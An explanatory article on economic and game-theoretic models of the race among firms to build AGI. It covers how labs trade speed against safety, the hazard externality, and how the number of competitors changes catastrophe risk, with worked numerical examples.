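# Speed versus safety in the race to AGI: how firms trade the chance of arriving first against the risk of catastrophe

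## The choice between speed and safety, and how it is modelled

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, each with limited chips, researchers and time. A company cannot use the same resources both to reach AGI sooner and to make catastrophe less likely. Since 2013, economists and game theorists have modelled this choice mathematically. They usually study a firm that knows about the danger and would itself suffer from it, and ask how much safety the firm would still give up to arrive first.

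The catastrophe is often called doom, a disaster that AGI causes and that harms every firm, whoever built the system. Doom may, but need not, mean human extinction. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, applies his model equally to a sudden loss of most traditional jobs, with severe social consequences.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing AI development until safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. Their firms are still racing, however. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that month that provides for safety audits, but Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that it does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

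### Why speed and safety draw on the same resources

The trade-off between speed and safety is clearest in how a lab uses its chips. In Gan's description, a leading lab uses its computing power to serve customers, train stronger models (capability research), and study how to make models less likely to cause harm (safety research). All three run on the same machines, so their shares must add up to one. Gan's illustrative lab at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety research.

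Researchers are scarce in much the same way, since someone preparing the next training run is not looking for hidden faults in the last model. Safety work also needs time, which is a less obvious resource. People learn some of what they know about keeping AI safe by working with a given generation of models for a while, and a race leaves them less time to do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists less time and fewer resources for safety research as effects of racing, and adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

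Gan uses a scenario, which is not a forecast, to estimate how much slowing down would delay a lab. The scenario starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a lab gets from one to the other in 18 months. If the lab halves its research share, from 50 to 25 percent, it takes 22.1 months rather than 36, for two reasons. The lab's stock of computing power doubles every six months regardless, so a slower lab does its later work with more chips. Research also has diminishing returns, so four times the computing power only doubles the pace. A rival may get there first during the delay of about four months, but the lab reaches the end with four more months of safety knowledge. At the rate of learning that Gan assumes, that knowledge alone would lower the danger at that point by about 30 percent.

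Safety can also slow a firm down without using any chips. In Polborn's model, firms choose how tightly to restrict what their AI may do on its own. Imposing a restriction takes no resources, but it makes the technology less powerful and so less likely to win. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, return to the budget version, in which each firm divides scarce resources between arriving sooner and safety. The fraction that goes to arriving sooner is the firm's speed share.

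### A lab deciding whether to delay a model

Suppose two labs each have a nearly finished model that could become the first AGI. Each lab can either hold its model back for some months of safety testing, which leaves it with a speed share of 30 percent, or press on with a speed share of 60 percent. All the numbers here are illustrative. The probability of doom is 5 percent if both labs delay, 15 percent if one presses on, and 25 percent if both do. If the labs make the same choice, they are equally likely to arrive first. If only one presses on, it has an 80 percent chance of arriving first.

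A lab receives 100 (the prize) if it arrives first without doom, and 0 if another lab does. If doom occurs, every lab loses 100 (the doom loss). A lab's expected payoff is therefore the chance of no doom, times its chance of winning, times 100, minus the chance of doom times 100. If both labs delay, for instance, the chance of doom is 0.05 and each lab has a 0.5 chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 42.5.

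| Expected payoff to the lab | Rival delays | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Lab delays | 42.5 | 2 |
| Lab presses on | 53 | 12.5 |

The lab gets more by pressing on, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both press on and each gets 12.5, although each would have got 42.5 if both had delayed. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no firm can gain by changing its own choice alone. A lab that switched to delay by itself would drop from 12.5 to 2.

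A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which everyone's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who favour racing see the AI race this way, and argues against that view, partly because it holds that they overestimate what the winner gains. The numbers in the table show only that firms can end up taking a risk none of them likes without being ignorant of it or indifferent to it, which does not settle the dispute.

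Part of the problem is an externality, a harm that one party's decision imposes on others and that the party ignores when deciding. When one lab presses ahead while its rival delays, the chance of catastrophe rises from 5 to 15 percent for both, but the lab that presses ahead counts only its own share of the loss. Gan calls the ignored danger to others the hazard externality.

The odds of four to one come from a contest success function, a rule that turns firms' speeds or strengths into their chances of winning. Polborn uses a standard one. With two firms it gives firm 1 a winning chance of

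x₁ᵅ / (x₁ᵅ + x₂ᵅ).

The variable x is the strength of a firm's technology in Polborn's model and the firm's speed share in the example. The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is. With α = 2, speed shares of 60 and 30 percent give the faster firm a 3,600 / (3,600 + 900), or 80 percent, chance of winning. When α is near zero, the outcome is close to random and effort hardly matters, and when α is very large, the stronger firm is almost certain to win.

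The table gives doom as a single probability. Models that follow a race through time instead use a hazard, which is the rate per unit of time at which an event occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. A hazard can also describe a welcome event. When the event is a discovery, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, suggests "success rate" as the better term.

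### From patent races to AI races

Economists first used hazards to model patent races, in which several firms compete to be first with an invention. In Loury's (1979) *Market structure and innovation*, each firm pays a sum at the start, which gives it a constant hazard of making the discovery. A firm's chance of being first is its own hazard divided by the sum of all firms' hazards, which is Polborn's formula with α = 1. As more firms join, each one spends less, but the total effort grows and the invention arrives sooner.

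In *Market structure and innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) had firms pay for research as they go, until one succeeds. With that one change, each firm tries harder when it has more rivals. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, wrote both models in the same notation, which makes them easy to compare. With a prize of 1, a discount rate of 10 percent a year, and a cost equal to half the square of the firm's hazard, two firms in Loury's version each choose a hazard of 0.50 a year. Adding a third firm lowers each hazard to 0.46 but raises the total from 1.00 to 1.39, which cuts the expected wait from a year to under nine months. In Lee and Wilde's version, with the same values, adding a third firm raises each hazard from 0.70 to 0.81.

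A firm that pays as it goes compares the prize with the value of still being in the race. More rivals lower that value, so the firm spends faster to end the race sooner. Vickers warns against reading too much into the contrast, since one model assumes a single outlay and the other a running cost. A firm in Lee and Wilde's race may spend at a higher rate and still spend less in total, because the race ends sooner. Even so, the contrast is an early sign that a model's results can depend heavily on a seemingly minor assumption about when firms pay.

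Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition can make research faster than is good for society. In these earlier models, the invention could not destroy the firms competing for it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, added that possibility. In its model, teams that skimp on safety move faster, and a disaster ruins all of them.

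### Four assumptions that separate the models

Anyone who models the AI race has to make assumptions about what determines who wins, whose safety choices determine the risk of catastrophe, how bad losing is compared with a catastrophe, and whether firms choose once or keep adjusting. Each of these assumptions can change what the two labs in the example do.

They pressed on because doubling the speed share turned an even contest into odds of four to one. If α is lowered from 2 to 1, the same effort gives odds of only two to one. Delaying is then the better choice whatever the rival does, though the margin is small: 42.5 against 41.7 if the rival delays, and 13.3 against 12.5 if it presses on. Conversely, Polborn proves in general that if an advantage is decisive enough, every firm drops all restraint, even when the prize is tiny compared with the loss from a catastrophe. Armstrong and his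 co-authors built their model at that extreme. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each firm has a score that depends on its capability and falls with the precautions it takes, and the highest score wins. In Gan's model the odds depend on arrival dates, and therefore on how many months a lab can gain on the others.

Models differ in whose safety choices determine the risk of catastrophe. In the example, each lab that presses on adds ten percentage points to the danger, and in Gan's model each lab likewise contributes its own hazard. In Polborn's model only the most reckless firm matters, because the catastrophe happens if any firm crosses an unknown threshold. If the example uses Polborn's rule, so that one hasty lab is enough to bring the danger to 25 percent, and α stays at 1, a lab does best to delay when its rival delays (42.5 against 25) and to press on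 when its rival presses on (12.5 against 0). Both labs delaying and both pressing on are therefore Nash equilibria. The labs can end up in the second because each expects the other to press on, and delaying alone would give up ground without reducing the danger.

Armstrong and his co-authors count only the winner's safety, reasoning that everyone else stops once one team succeeds. If a careful winner brings a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and a hasty one 25 percent, a race between one of each ends in catastrophe about 18 percent of the time. A careful firm therefore protects everyone by winning, unlike in Polborn's model. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds of development in which disaster strikes only the firm that skipped its precautions. A careless rival can harm a careful firm only by beating it, so the model has no hazard externality.

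Of the model's assumptions, the value of losing may be the one people disagree about most sincerely. The example put defeat at 0 and doom at −100. Suppose a lab thinks a rival's victory is as bad as doom, and so puts defeat at −100 too. With α at 1 and the original doom probabilities, delay had been the better choice. Now pressing on is again better whatever the rival does. It yields 13.3 against −5 for delay if the rival delays, and −25 against −43.3 if the rival presses on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes a similar view, in which the first to reach AGI gains lasting military and economic dominance over the second, and an actor that sees coming second as infinitely bad will rationally strip away its safeguards.

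Polborn describes the opposite view, from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. When its scientists first feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity. In Polborn's terms, someone with this view puts the value of winning at zero. Compton later settled on a limit of about three chances in a million, and the project went ahead when the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision pure fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. The same objection applies to estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI.

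The last assumption is that both labs choose once, without seeing each other's move. Armstrong's team, Polborn, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues all model the race this way. In Loury's model and its close relatives, past research also doesn't improve a firm's chances today, so no firm can pull ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues argued in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that such a contest is not really a race. If past research does improve a firm's chances and firms can respond to one another, they may compete hard while nearly level, and a firm that falls too far behind drops out.

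Fudenberg and Koh model this kind of reaction in AI, with two firms that can change speed at any moment and a danger that begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of a steadily rising level of safety. A firm that can watch its rival can also make its own restraint depend on what it sees. If the two labs in the table faced the same choice again with each new model, a lab that pressed on while the other held back would gain 10.5 once and then lose 30 in every later round in which both pressed on. The threat of those losses works only if later rounds are worth having, so it fails if the first AGI takes everything. It is also weaker when labs can hide what they have built, because a lab can then open up a long lead before its rival sees any reason to respond.

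## How one firm divides its resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* began with the question of whether one firm or many should develop AGI, co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). The answer depends on how each firm uses its resources when others are racing too.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves fewer for safety. Safety delays arrival but lowers the conditional doom risk, which is the probability of doom once someone has built AGI. According to the Harris School's account, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that an AGI developed or deployed unsafely might cause doom. Doom harms even a firm that has left the market. The paper's results concern the number of firms, the resources each one has, and a market size above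 which firms race for an AGI with negative expected value.

The baseline model below uses a much simpler race with the same ingredients to show how a firm divides its resources between speed and safety. It is an illustration, and its equations and numbers are not those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

### The baseline model

Each of n firms has one unit of resources, of which it puts a share x into speed and the rest, y = 1 − x, into safety. A firm's chance of arriving first is its speed share divided by the sum of all firms' speed shares, which is the contest success function from the previous section with α = 1.

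The winner's safety share determines the survival probability q, which rises with y. The conditional doom risk is 1 − q. Payoffs work as in the earlier example of two labs, with V as the prize, D as the doom loss and 0 for a safe defeat. A firm's expected payoff is

(chance that it wins) × q × V − (chance of doom) × D.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the same rule for who wins, and every firm again suffers a loss if there is a disaster. In one version of its model, as here, only the winner's safety affects the risk of disaster. Firms buy computing power rather than starting with a fixed amount, and the equations, unlike those of the baseline model, are too complicated to solve by hand. A computer program finds the equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting each firm's choice to the others' latest choices until none of them changes.

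### What a little more speed gains and costs

Suppose every firm has the same speed share x, and one of them considers moving a little more from safety to speed.

The gain is a better chance of winning. That chance is x₁ / (x₁ + (n−1)x), where x₁ is the firm's own speed share. Starting from x₁ = x, it rises by (n−1)/(n²x) for each unit of extra speed. Winning is worth V if nothing goes wrong, which has probability q, so the marginal gain is

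(n−1)qV / (n²x).

The doom loss does not appear in this expression because the rivals' systems are just as dangerous as the firm's own. The extra speed lets the firm win some races that rivals would have won, but the chance of doom is the same whoever wins.

The cost comes from the safety work that the firm gives up. Each unit lowers its survival probability by q′(y), the slope of the survival curve. This matters only if the firm wins, which happens one time in n. When it does matter, the firm loses the prize it would have had and suffers doom as well, a swing of V + D. The marginal cost is

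q′(y)(V+D) / n.

In a symmetric equilibrium, where all firms choose the same split, the gain equals the cost. Setting them equal and multiplying both sides by nx / (q(V+D)) gives

x · q′/q = ((n−1)/n) · V/(V+D).

The left side is an elasticity, the percentage by which a firm's chance of survival falls when it goes 1 percent faster. The right side is the largest such fall the firm will accept. Its factor (n−1)/n is the chance that a rival wins, and so the most that the firm could add to its own chance of winning. The factor V/(V+D) is the prize as a fraction of the difference in payoff between winning safely and catastrophe.

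*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a catastrophe common to all players cancels out of the equilibrium conditions and so deters nobody. In the baseline model, it cancels only out of the gain from speed. A firm that could go faster without giving up any safety would ignore D, but here a firm must give up safety to go faster, so D still enters its decision through the loss from reduced safety.

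### Two firms

Let q = 0.9(1 − x), so even a firm that spends everything on safety faces a 10 percent risk of doom, and one that spends nothing on it is certain to cause doom. Let V = 1, D = 3 and n = 2. The left side of the condition becomes x/(1 − x), and the right side is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Each firm's speed share is therefore 1/9, or 11.1 percent. Survival is 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, so the conditional doom risk is 20 percent.

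At this point the marginal gain and the marginal cost are both 1.8, so one more percentage point of speed adds 0.018 to the firm's payoff by improving its chance of winning and subtracts 0.018 by increasing the danger. Larger changes lower the firm's expected payoff, which is now 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.20. If the firm alone doubles its speed share, it wins two times in three, but its payoff falls to −0.33. If it alone halves its speed share, its payoff falls to −0.27. Dropping out is worse, at −0.60, because the firm then faces the rival's danger with no chance of the prize.

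If both firms halved their speed shares, each would get a payoff of −0.025 instead of −0.20. But either firm could then return to 11.1 percent, raising its own payoff by 0.008 to −0.017 while lowering its rival's by 0.24. The hazard externality keeps the firms from holding back, even though each would gain very little by speeding up again.

### What fear of doom does

The table keeps everything in the example fixed except the doom loss.

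| Doom loss D (prize = 1) | Speed share | Conditional doom risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| 9 | 4.8% | 14.3% |
| 99 | 0.5% | 10.4% |

Even firms with no fear of doom put two-thirds of their resources into safety, because a winner whose system causes doom collects no prize. Raising D, the loss from doom, from 0 to 3 halves the risk. Raising it from 3 to 9 lowers the risk by less than six more percentage points. However large D is, the risk never falls below 10 percent, because safety work can't remove that part. The speed shares depend only on the ratio of D to the prize, V, so making both a hundred times larger doesn't change them, at least while budgets are fixed.

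Danger that a firm cannot reduce gives it no reason to slow down. Suppose AGI is much more dangerous than in the example, with q = 0.5(1 − x) instead of 0.9(1 − x). The conditional doom risk rises from 20 to 56 percent, yet both firms still choose a speed share of 11.1 percent. This is because the condition depends only on the percentage by which safety work changes the chance of survival, which is the same in both cases.

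Polborn finds something close to the reverse. In his worked example, firms restrict a technology twice as tightly when it is twice as dangerous, so the probability of catastrophe stays the same. Firms there can always reduce the risk by tightening restrictions, all the way to zero. His general condition has almost the same form as the baseline's. With α = 1 and the same symbols, the right side is ((n−1)/n) · V/(V+nD), so the doom loss counts n times instead of once. In Polborn's model the most reckless firm can cause the catastrophe without winning the contest, whereas in the baseline model a firm's carelessness matters only if it wins, which happens in one case in n. With Polborn's rule, the two firms in the example could settle at a speed share of 6.7 percent and a doom risk of 16 percent, though an all-out race would also be an equilibrium.

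### Why the speed share is a poor measure of danger

The example assumes that each unit of safety work helps as much as the one before, but returns more often diminish. Jensen and colleagues assume that safety grows as a power of the compute spent on it, and cite evidence of such scaling on some AI safety benchmarks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety comes without dedicated compute, for example from studying models it has already deployed, and that the rest grows with the square root of the safety share.

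Suppose survival in the two-firm example is 0.9 times the square root of y. Each firm then puts 20 percent of its resources into speed, up from 11.1 percent, but the doom risk barely changes, at 19.5 percent. With a fourth root, the speed share rises to 33 percent and the risk falls slightly further, to 18.7 percent. The firms spend less on safety because the last units of that spending barely reduced the risk. Someone who saw only the budgets would think the firms in the fourth-root case were three times as reckless as those in the original example, even though their doom risk is slightly lower.

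The condition can also be used to infer a firm's beliefs from its budget. Gan's illustrative lab, described earlier, spends ten times as much on capability research as on safety research. In the baseline model, two firms with V = 1 and D = 3 would choose that split only if doubling the safety budget raised the chance of survival by less than 1 percent. Even if the firms were indifferent to doom (D = 0), the figure would be only about 3.5 percent. A firm with this split must think that more safety spending barely improves the chance of survival, or that a small lead matters much more than the baseline allows. A more decisive contest does push firms toward speed, because α multiplies the right side of the condition. With α = 2, the original example has a speed share of 20 percent and a doom risk of 28 percent.

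### A lone firm and the effect of impatience

With one firm, (n−1)/n is zero. Nobody can beat the firm to the prize, so it gains nothing from speed and does best to put as little into speed as it can without stopping altogether. The doom risk is then just above 10 percent. The firm has the same V and D as the two rivals, so it is no more public-spirited than they are.

It would, however, take almost forever to arrive, and the baseline model has no clock to make that matter. One can be added by letting a speed share of x give a firm a hazard of x per year of reaching AGI. A firm that put everything into speed would wait one year on average, and a firm at 11.1 percent would wait nine. The chance of arriving first is still x divided by total speed, as in Loury's patent race. If the firm discounts the future at a rate r per year, the lone firm's payoff is

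x/(x+r) × [qV − (1−q)D].

The fraction x/(x+r) is the value today of one unit received on arrival. It rises with speed, while the term in brackets falls. In the example, the best speed share is √(r² + r/6) − r. The table compares this share with the one two rivals choose when they discount at the same rate.

| Discount rate | Lone firm: speed share | Lone firm: doom risk | Two rivals: speed share | Two rivals: doom risk |
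|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | just above 0% | just above 10% | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| 3% a year | 4.7% | 14.2% | 10.6% | 19.5% |
| 10% a year | 6.3% | 15.7% | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| No limit | 8.3% | 17.5% | 8.3% | 17.5% |

Impatience makes a lone firm move faster. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, its speed has already risen more than halfway to its upper limit. But no amount of impatience makes it as fast as two perfectly patient rivals. A firm that discounts heavily cares less about both a distant prize and a distant catastrophe.

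In the last two columns, impatience slows the rivals down because each expects to lose by the race as a whole (its payoff was −0.20), and a firm that discounts benefits from putting off the end of the race. If doom only deprived firms of the prize, with D = 0, each would expect to gain from the race, and impatience would speed it up, raising the speed share from 33 percent towards 50. Fudenberg and Koh assume this milder kind of disaster, which ends both firms' profits but does them no further harm, and accordingly find that a lower discount rate favours restraint. Whether patient firms are safer therefore depends partly on whether doom is worse for a firm than going out of business.

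Gan also finds, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, that ordinary impatience explains little of the labs' speed. At a discount rate of about 3 percent a year, discounting and the hazard externality together account for about a tenth of the pressure needed to make three labs race as fast as he assumes they do. The rest has to come from the contest for the prize.

### A fixed budget

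Treating a firm's computing power as fixed is a fair approximation over a year or two. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use, and says it buys most of it under multi-year commitments made well in advance. Over a longer period, firms can buy more. In Jensen and colleagues' model, they do so at a market price, and a larger prize makes them spend more on the race as well as divide their spending differently. Whether the extra spending makes doom more or less likely depends on how quickly computing power improves safety compared with performance.

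The pool that Anthropic describes also serves customers, a use that the baseline model leaves out. A lab can take computing power for safety from those customers, which need not slow its research. In Gan's scenario for a single regulated lab, customers start with 45 percent of the computing power and safety research with 5 percent. If customers give up services worth about two months of what they would normally receive during the 18-month period, the safety share can rise to almost 15 percent for the whole period, with every capability still arriving on its original date. Spending more of the safety budget early works better, because knowledge gained early protects everything that follows. It cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger at full speed is lower.

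These percentages follow from risk judgments that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates. Still, they make the baseline's choice between speed and safety look starker than it has to be. But in Gan's scenario a regulator chooses for the lab, which has no interests of its own. A real lab pays for its next chips with customers' money, so serving customers less may slow it down later.

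Taking computing power for safety from capability research slows the lab, which gives it more time to learn before each new capability arrives. At the split with 15 percent for safety, Gan calculates that a unit of safety research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more if its computing power comes from capability research than if it comes from customer services. But slowing capability research also delays the finished technology and any benefits to customers. The firm gives up less by taking the computing power from customer services if all the computing power that research no longer needs at the end can go to customers, and by taking it from capability research if none of it can.

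### One winner

In the baseline model, the loser of a safe race gets nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) instead gives a safe winner 1 and a safe loser 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Using these values in the baseline model replaces V/(V+D) with W/(V+D), because a firm that wins now gives up what it would have received as the loser. The other side of the firm's tradeoff stays the same. If the loser gets half as much as the winner, the speed share in the two-firm example falls from 11.1 to 5.9 percent and the doom risk from 20 to 15.3 percent. If both get the same amount, neither has a reason to hurry. How much a firm will risk to win therefore depends on the gap between first and second place, which can be small even when the technology is immensely valuable.

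There may also be no single finishing line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall, by less, with its rival's, so both firms earn more when they advance equally. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms can also benefit from coming second. A firm may delay releasing its AI to learn from a rival's experiments without running the risk itself. Competition can then produce too little deployment as well as too much haste. Haste is more likely when the first mover has a large advantage and when the firms' technologies are similar. However, waiting for a rival to try first offers little protection if the danger is a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

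### Safety work that also helps speed

In the baseline model, safety work never brings AGI closer. This assumption is too strict, because a system that does what its developers want is also more useful. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a single parameter determines whether safety falls or rises with performance, so the "safety tax" (what a developer gives up to make a system safe) can be positive, zero or negative. Their example of a low tax is the self-driving car, which few people would buy unless it were both capable and safe.

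A small overlap between safety work and speed work makes a large difference to the risk. Suppose each unit of safety work yields 5 percent as much speed as a unit spent directly on speed. In the two-firm example, the share of resources spent directly on speed then falls from 11.1 to 6.4 percent, and the doom risk falls from 20 to 15.8 percent. If the overlap is one-ninth (11.1 percent), both firms put everything into safety and the risk falls to its minimum of 10 percent. In both cases the firms progress exactly as fast as before, because the speed gained from safety work makes up for the cut in direct spending on speed.

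Beyond that point, more overlap only makes both firms faster. This is harmless in a model that leaves out time, but not if people need time to learn how to control each generation of AI. Overlap also makes rules harder to write. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing how a lab divides its resources before knowing how safety research works, unless safety work also advances capability. In that case, the regulator does not know in advance how large the loss from a given rule will be.

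### Known probabilities

Nobody knows the survival curve for AGI, but in the baseline model this uncertainty doesn't change what firms choose. If the 0.9 in the example could be either 1.0 or 0.8, with equal probability, each firm makes the same choice as before, because its expected payoff depends only on the average. A firm in this model can't wait until it learns the true value or spend resources to find it out.

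Jensen and colleagues let firms disagree about how productive safety work is, and a firm that thinks safety is easy to achieve spends less on it. Suppose the true chance of survival is 0.9 times y, as in the original example, but both firms believe it follows the fourth-root curve, on which cutting safety lowers survival only slightly. Each firm then puts a third of its resources into speed. They think the doom risk is 18.7 percent, slightly lower than the 20 percent that well-informed firms would accept. The true risk is 40 percent, the same as if neither firm had feared doom.

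## How the number of firms changes the risk

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, they collectively put more of it into speed, and the conditional doom risk rises. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," co-author Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026). A year earlier, Mattias Polborn, another of the paper's three authors, had published a model in which a third competitor usually makes the race safer. The two results rest on different assumptions about whose system can cause the catastrophe.

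### More firms in the baseline model

In the baseline model, as in the 2026 paper, the risk rises with the number of firms. When V = 1 and D = 3, two firms each have a speed share of 11.1 percent, and the doom risk is 20 percent. With three firms, the speed share is 14.3 percent and the risk is 22.9 percent. The risk rises to 25 percent with five firms and 26.5 percent with ten.

The increases shrink because the number of firms affects the speed share only through (n−1)/n, the chance that a rival wins. That chance is 50 percent with one rival and 67 percent with two, so the third firm adds 17 percentage points, while the tenth adds about one. However many firms join, the speed share stays below 20 percent and the doom risk below 28 percent. The risk rises most from one firm to two, when it doubles from about 10 percent to 20.

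These figures are based on the assumption that danger depends on the fraction of its resources that the winner spends on safety. Under this assumption, total speed rises by 29 percent if three firms divide the resources that two firms had, and nearly doubles if the third firm brings its own. The doom risk is 22.9 percent in both cases.

Splitting a pool is much worse if safety depends on the amount a firm spends. Each of the three firms has two-thirds of the old budget and must do its own safety work. If survival equals 0.9 times the amount spent on safety, the doom risk would be 48.6 percent. Most of the increase in risk comes from doing the same safety research three times on small budgets, not from haste, and firms could avoid much of it by sharing their safety findings.

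### A race in which any firm can trigger the catastrophe

In Polborn's model, firms keep competing after one of them succeeds, each using its own version of the technology. The variable x measures a firm's recklessness, meaning how loosely it restricts its technology. The unknown critical level of x that triggers the catastrophe is the same for every firm.

Firm i's expected payoff is

Uᵢ = [1 − F(x_max)] × (xᵢᵅ / Σxⱼᵅ) × πᵢ − F(x_max).

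Here x_max is the recklessness of the most reckless firm, and F(x_max) is the probability that it reaches the critical level. The fraction in the middle is the contest success function, where α measures how decisive an advantage is. Polborn sets the loss from a catastrophe at 1, so πᵢ is the value firm i puts on winning relative to that loss. In the baseline's terms, π is V/D, which is one-third in the running example. The contest fraction can also represent a firm's share of the market, so the model does not require a single winner.

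Take a firm that is more careful than the most reckless one. Its restraint has no effect on the danger, because somebody else already sets x_max. If it loosens its restrictions until it matches that rival, its chances improve and nobody is any less safe. So in any equilibrium in which firms do not randomise, they all choose the same x. This holds even when some of them fear the catastrophe far more than others do. (If being reckless also costs money, a firm that cares much less about winning may stay below the rest.)

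An all-out race is therefore always an equilibrium too, but Polborn concentrates on the least risky one. He cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who argued that players in this kind of game naturally settle on the best equilibrium. Polborn notes that firms would certainly reach it if they moved in turn. If they move simultaneously, they may not, and a single firm that expects an all-out race can make the outcome worse for everyone.

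The firm that values winning most determines how low the common level of x can go, because it is the first to be tempted to choose a higher x. Polborn works through a case in which the risk is proportional to x. With two firms and α = 1, the lowest sustainable risk is 4.3 percent if both have π = 0.2. If one of them has π = 1 instead, the lowest sustainable risk is 14.3 percent, and the cautious firm matches the higher x.

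The condition that an equilibrium must satisfy is

(n−1)πα / (n(n+π)) ≤ survival elasticity.

In this condition, n is the number of firms and π belongs to the firm that values winning most. The survival elasticity is defined as in the baseline model, but with recklessness in place of speed. If a 1 percent rise in recklessness lowers survival from 60 to 58.8 percent, the elasticity is 2. The left side measures how tempting it is to be slightly more reckless than everyone else. Firms can remain restrained only if the danger rises fast enough with recklessness to outweigh that temptation.

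### When two rivals are the worst case

With α = 1, the left side is π/(2(2+π)) for two firms and 2π/(3(3+π)) for three. The value for three is larger only if 4(2+π) exceeds 3(3+π), which simplifies to π > 1. At π = 1 both values are 1/6. At π = 3 they are 0.30 and 0.33, so three firms are worse than two.

The table gives the risk of catastrophe in the least risky equilibrium of Polborn's proportional case, again with α = 1.

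| Firms | π = 1/3 | π = 1 | π = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 14.3% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 7.6% | 17.2% |

Even at π = 3, the risk peaks at three firms and then falls. Adding a firm to n existing ones raises the risk only if π is greater than n² − n − 1, so a fourth firm raises it only if π is greater than 5.

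A player with π = 1 would accept a coin toss between winning and catastrophe over safely getting nothing. Polborn thinks almost everybody would refuse, and so regards π below 1 as a mild assumption. It surely is for a person contemplating human extinction, but that is less obvious for a company, whose owners may count catastrophe as no worse than bankruptcy while expecting an enormous prize. A firm's π also depends on how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be. If a firm with V = 1 and D = 3 values a rival's victory at −1 rather than 0, it gains 2 from winning instead of losing, and 2 from losing instead of catastrophe. Its π is then 1, and the third firm no longer helps.

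Such beliefs may be common among the industry's leaders. The economist Tyler Cowen, drawing on a book by Kevin Roose, writes that Amodei, Altman and Musk each distrust the others with very powerful AI and sincerely think their own company should win. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, still favours a rough tie in a highly competitive market. In Polborn's model, a tie among many firms is safer than a race between two if no firm wants to win too badly. The rivalries Cowen describes are a reason to doubt that this condition holds.

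The benefit of extra firms is also smaller than Polborn's formula suggests when an advantage is very decisive. His condition ensures that no firm gains from a small increase in recklessness, but a firm might still gain from a large one. With α = 1 this makes no difference. In a case that Polborn plots, with π = 0.1 and α = 30, the formula gives a risk of 42 percent for two firms and 21 percent for ten. But at 21 percent, one of the ten could loosen its restrictions by a tenth, raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent, and be better off overall despite the added risk. The lowest risk at which none of the ten would want to do this is about 34 percent. Going from two firms to ten therefore still reduces the risk, but by about 7 percentage points rather than 21.

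A more basic difficulty is that new firms may be unlike the old ones. Two firms with π = 1/3 can hold the risk at 6.7 percent. If a third firm like them joins, the risk falls to 6.3 percent, but if the newcomer has π = 1, the risk rises to 14.3 percent. The more firms there are, the more likely one of them is to be unusually keen to win. Polborn's result compares industries in which the keenest firm is equally keen, but a government deciding whether to encourage new entrants could not be sure that they would be no keener than the existing firms.

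### Why the models disagree

The two models differ in what a firm loses by going faster, but the gain is the same in both when α = 1. This gain is proportional to (n−1)/n², which falls from 0.25 with two firms to 0.09 with ten, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many firms.

The baseline model divides the whole loss of V + D by the number of firms, n, because a firm's carelessness matters only if that firm wins. In the example, the result falls by 80 percent, from 2 to 0.4, as n rises from two to ten. The gain from haste falls by only 64 percent, so haste becomes more attractive.

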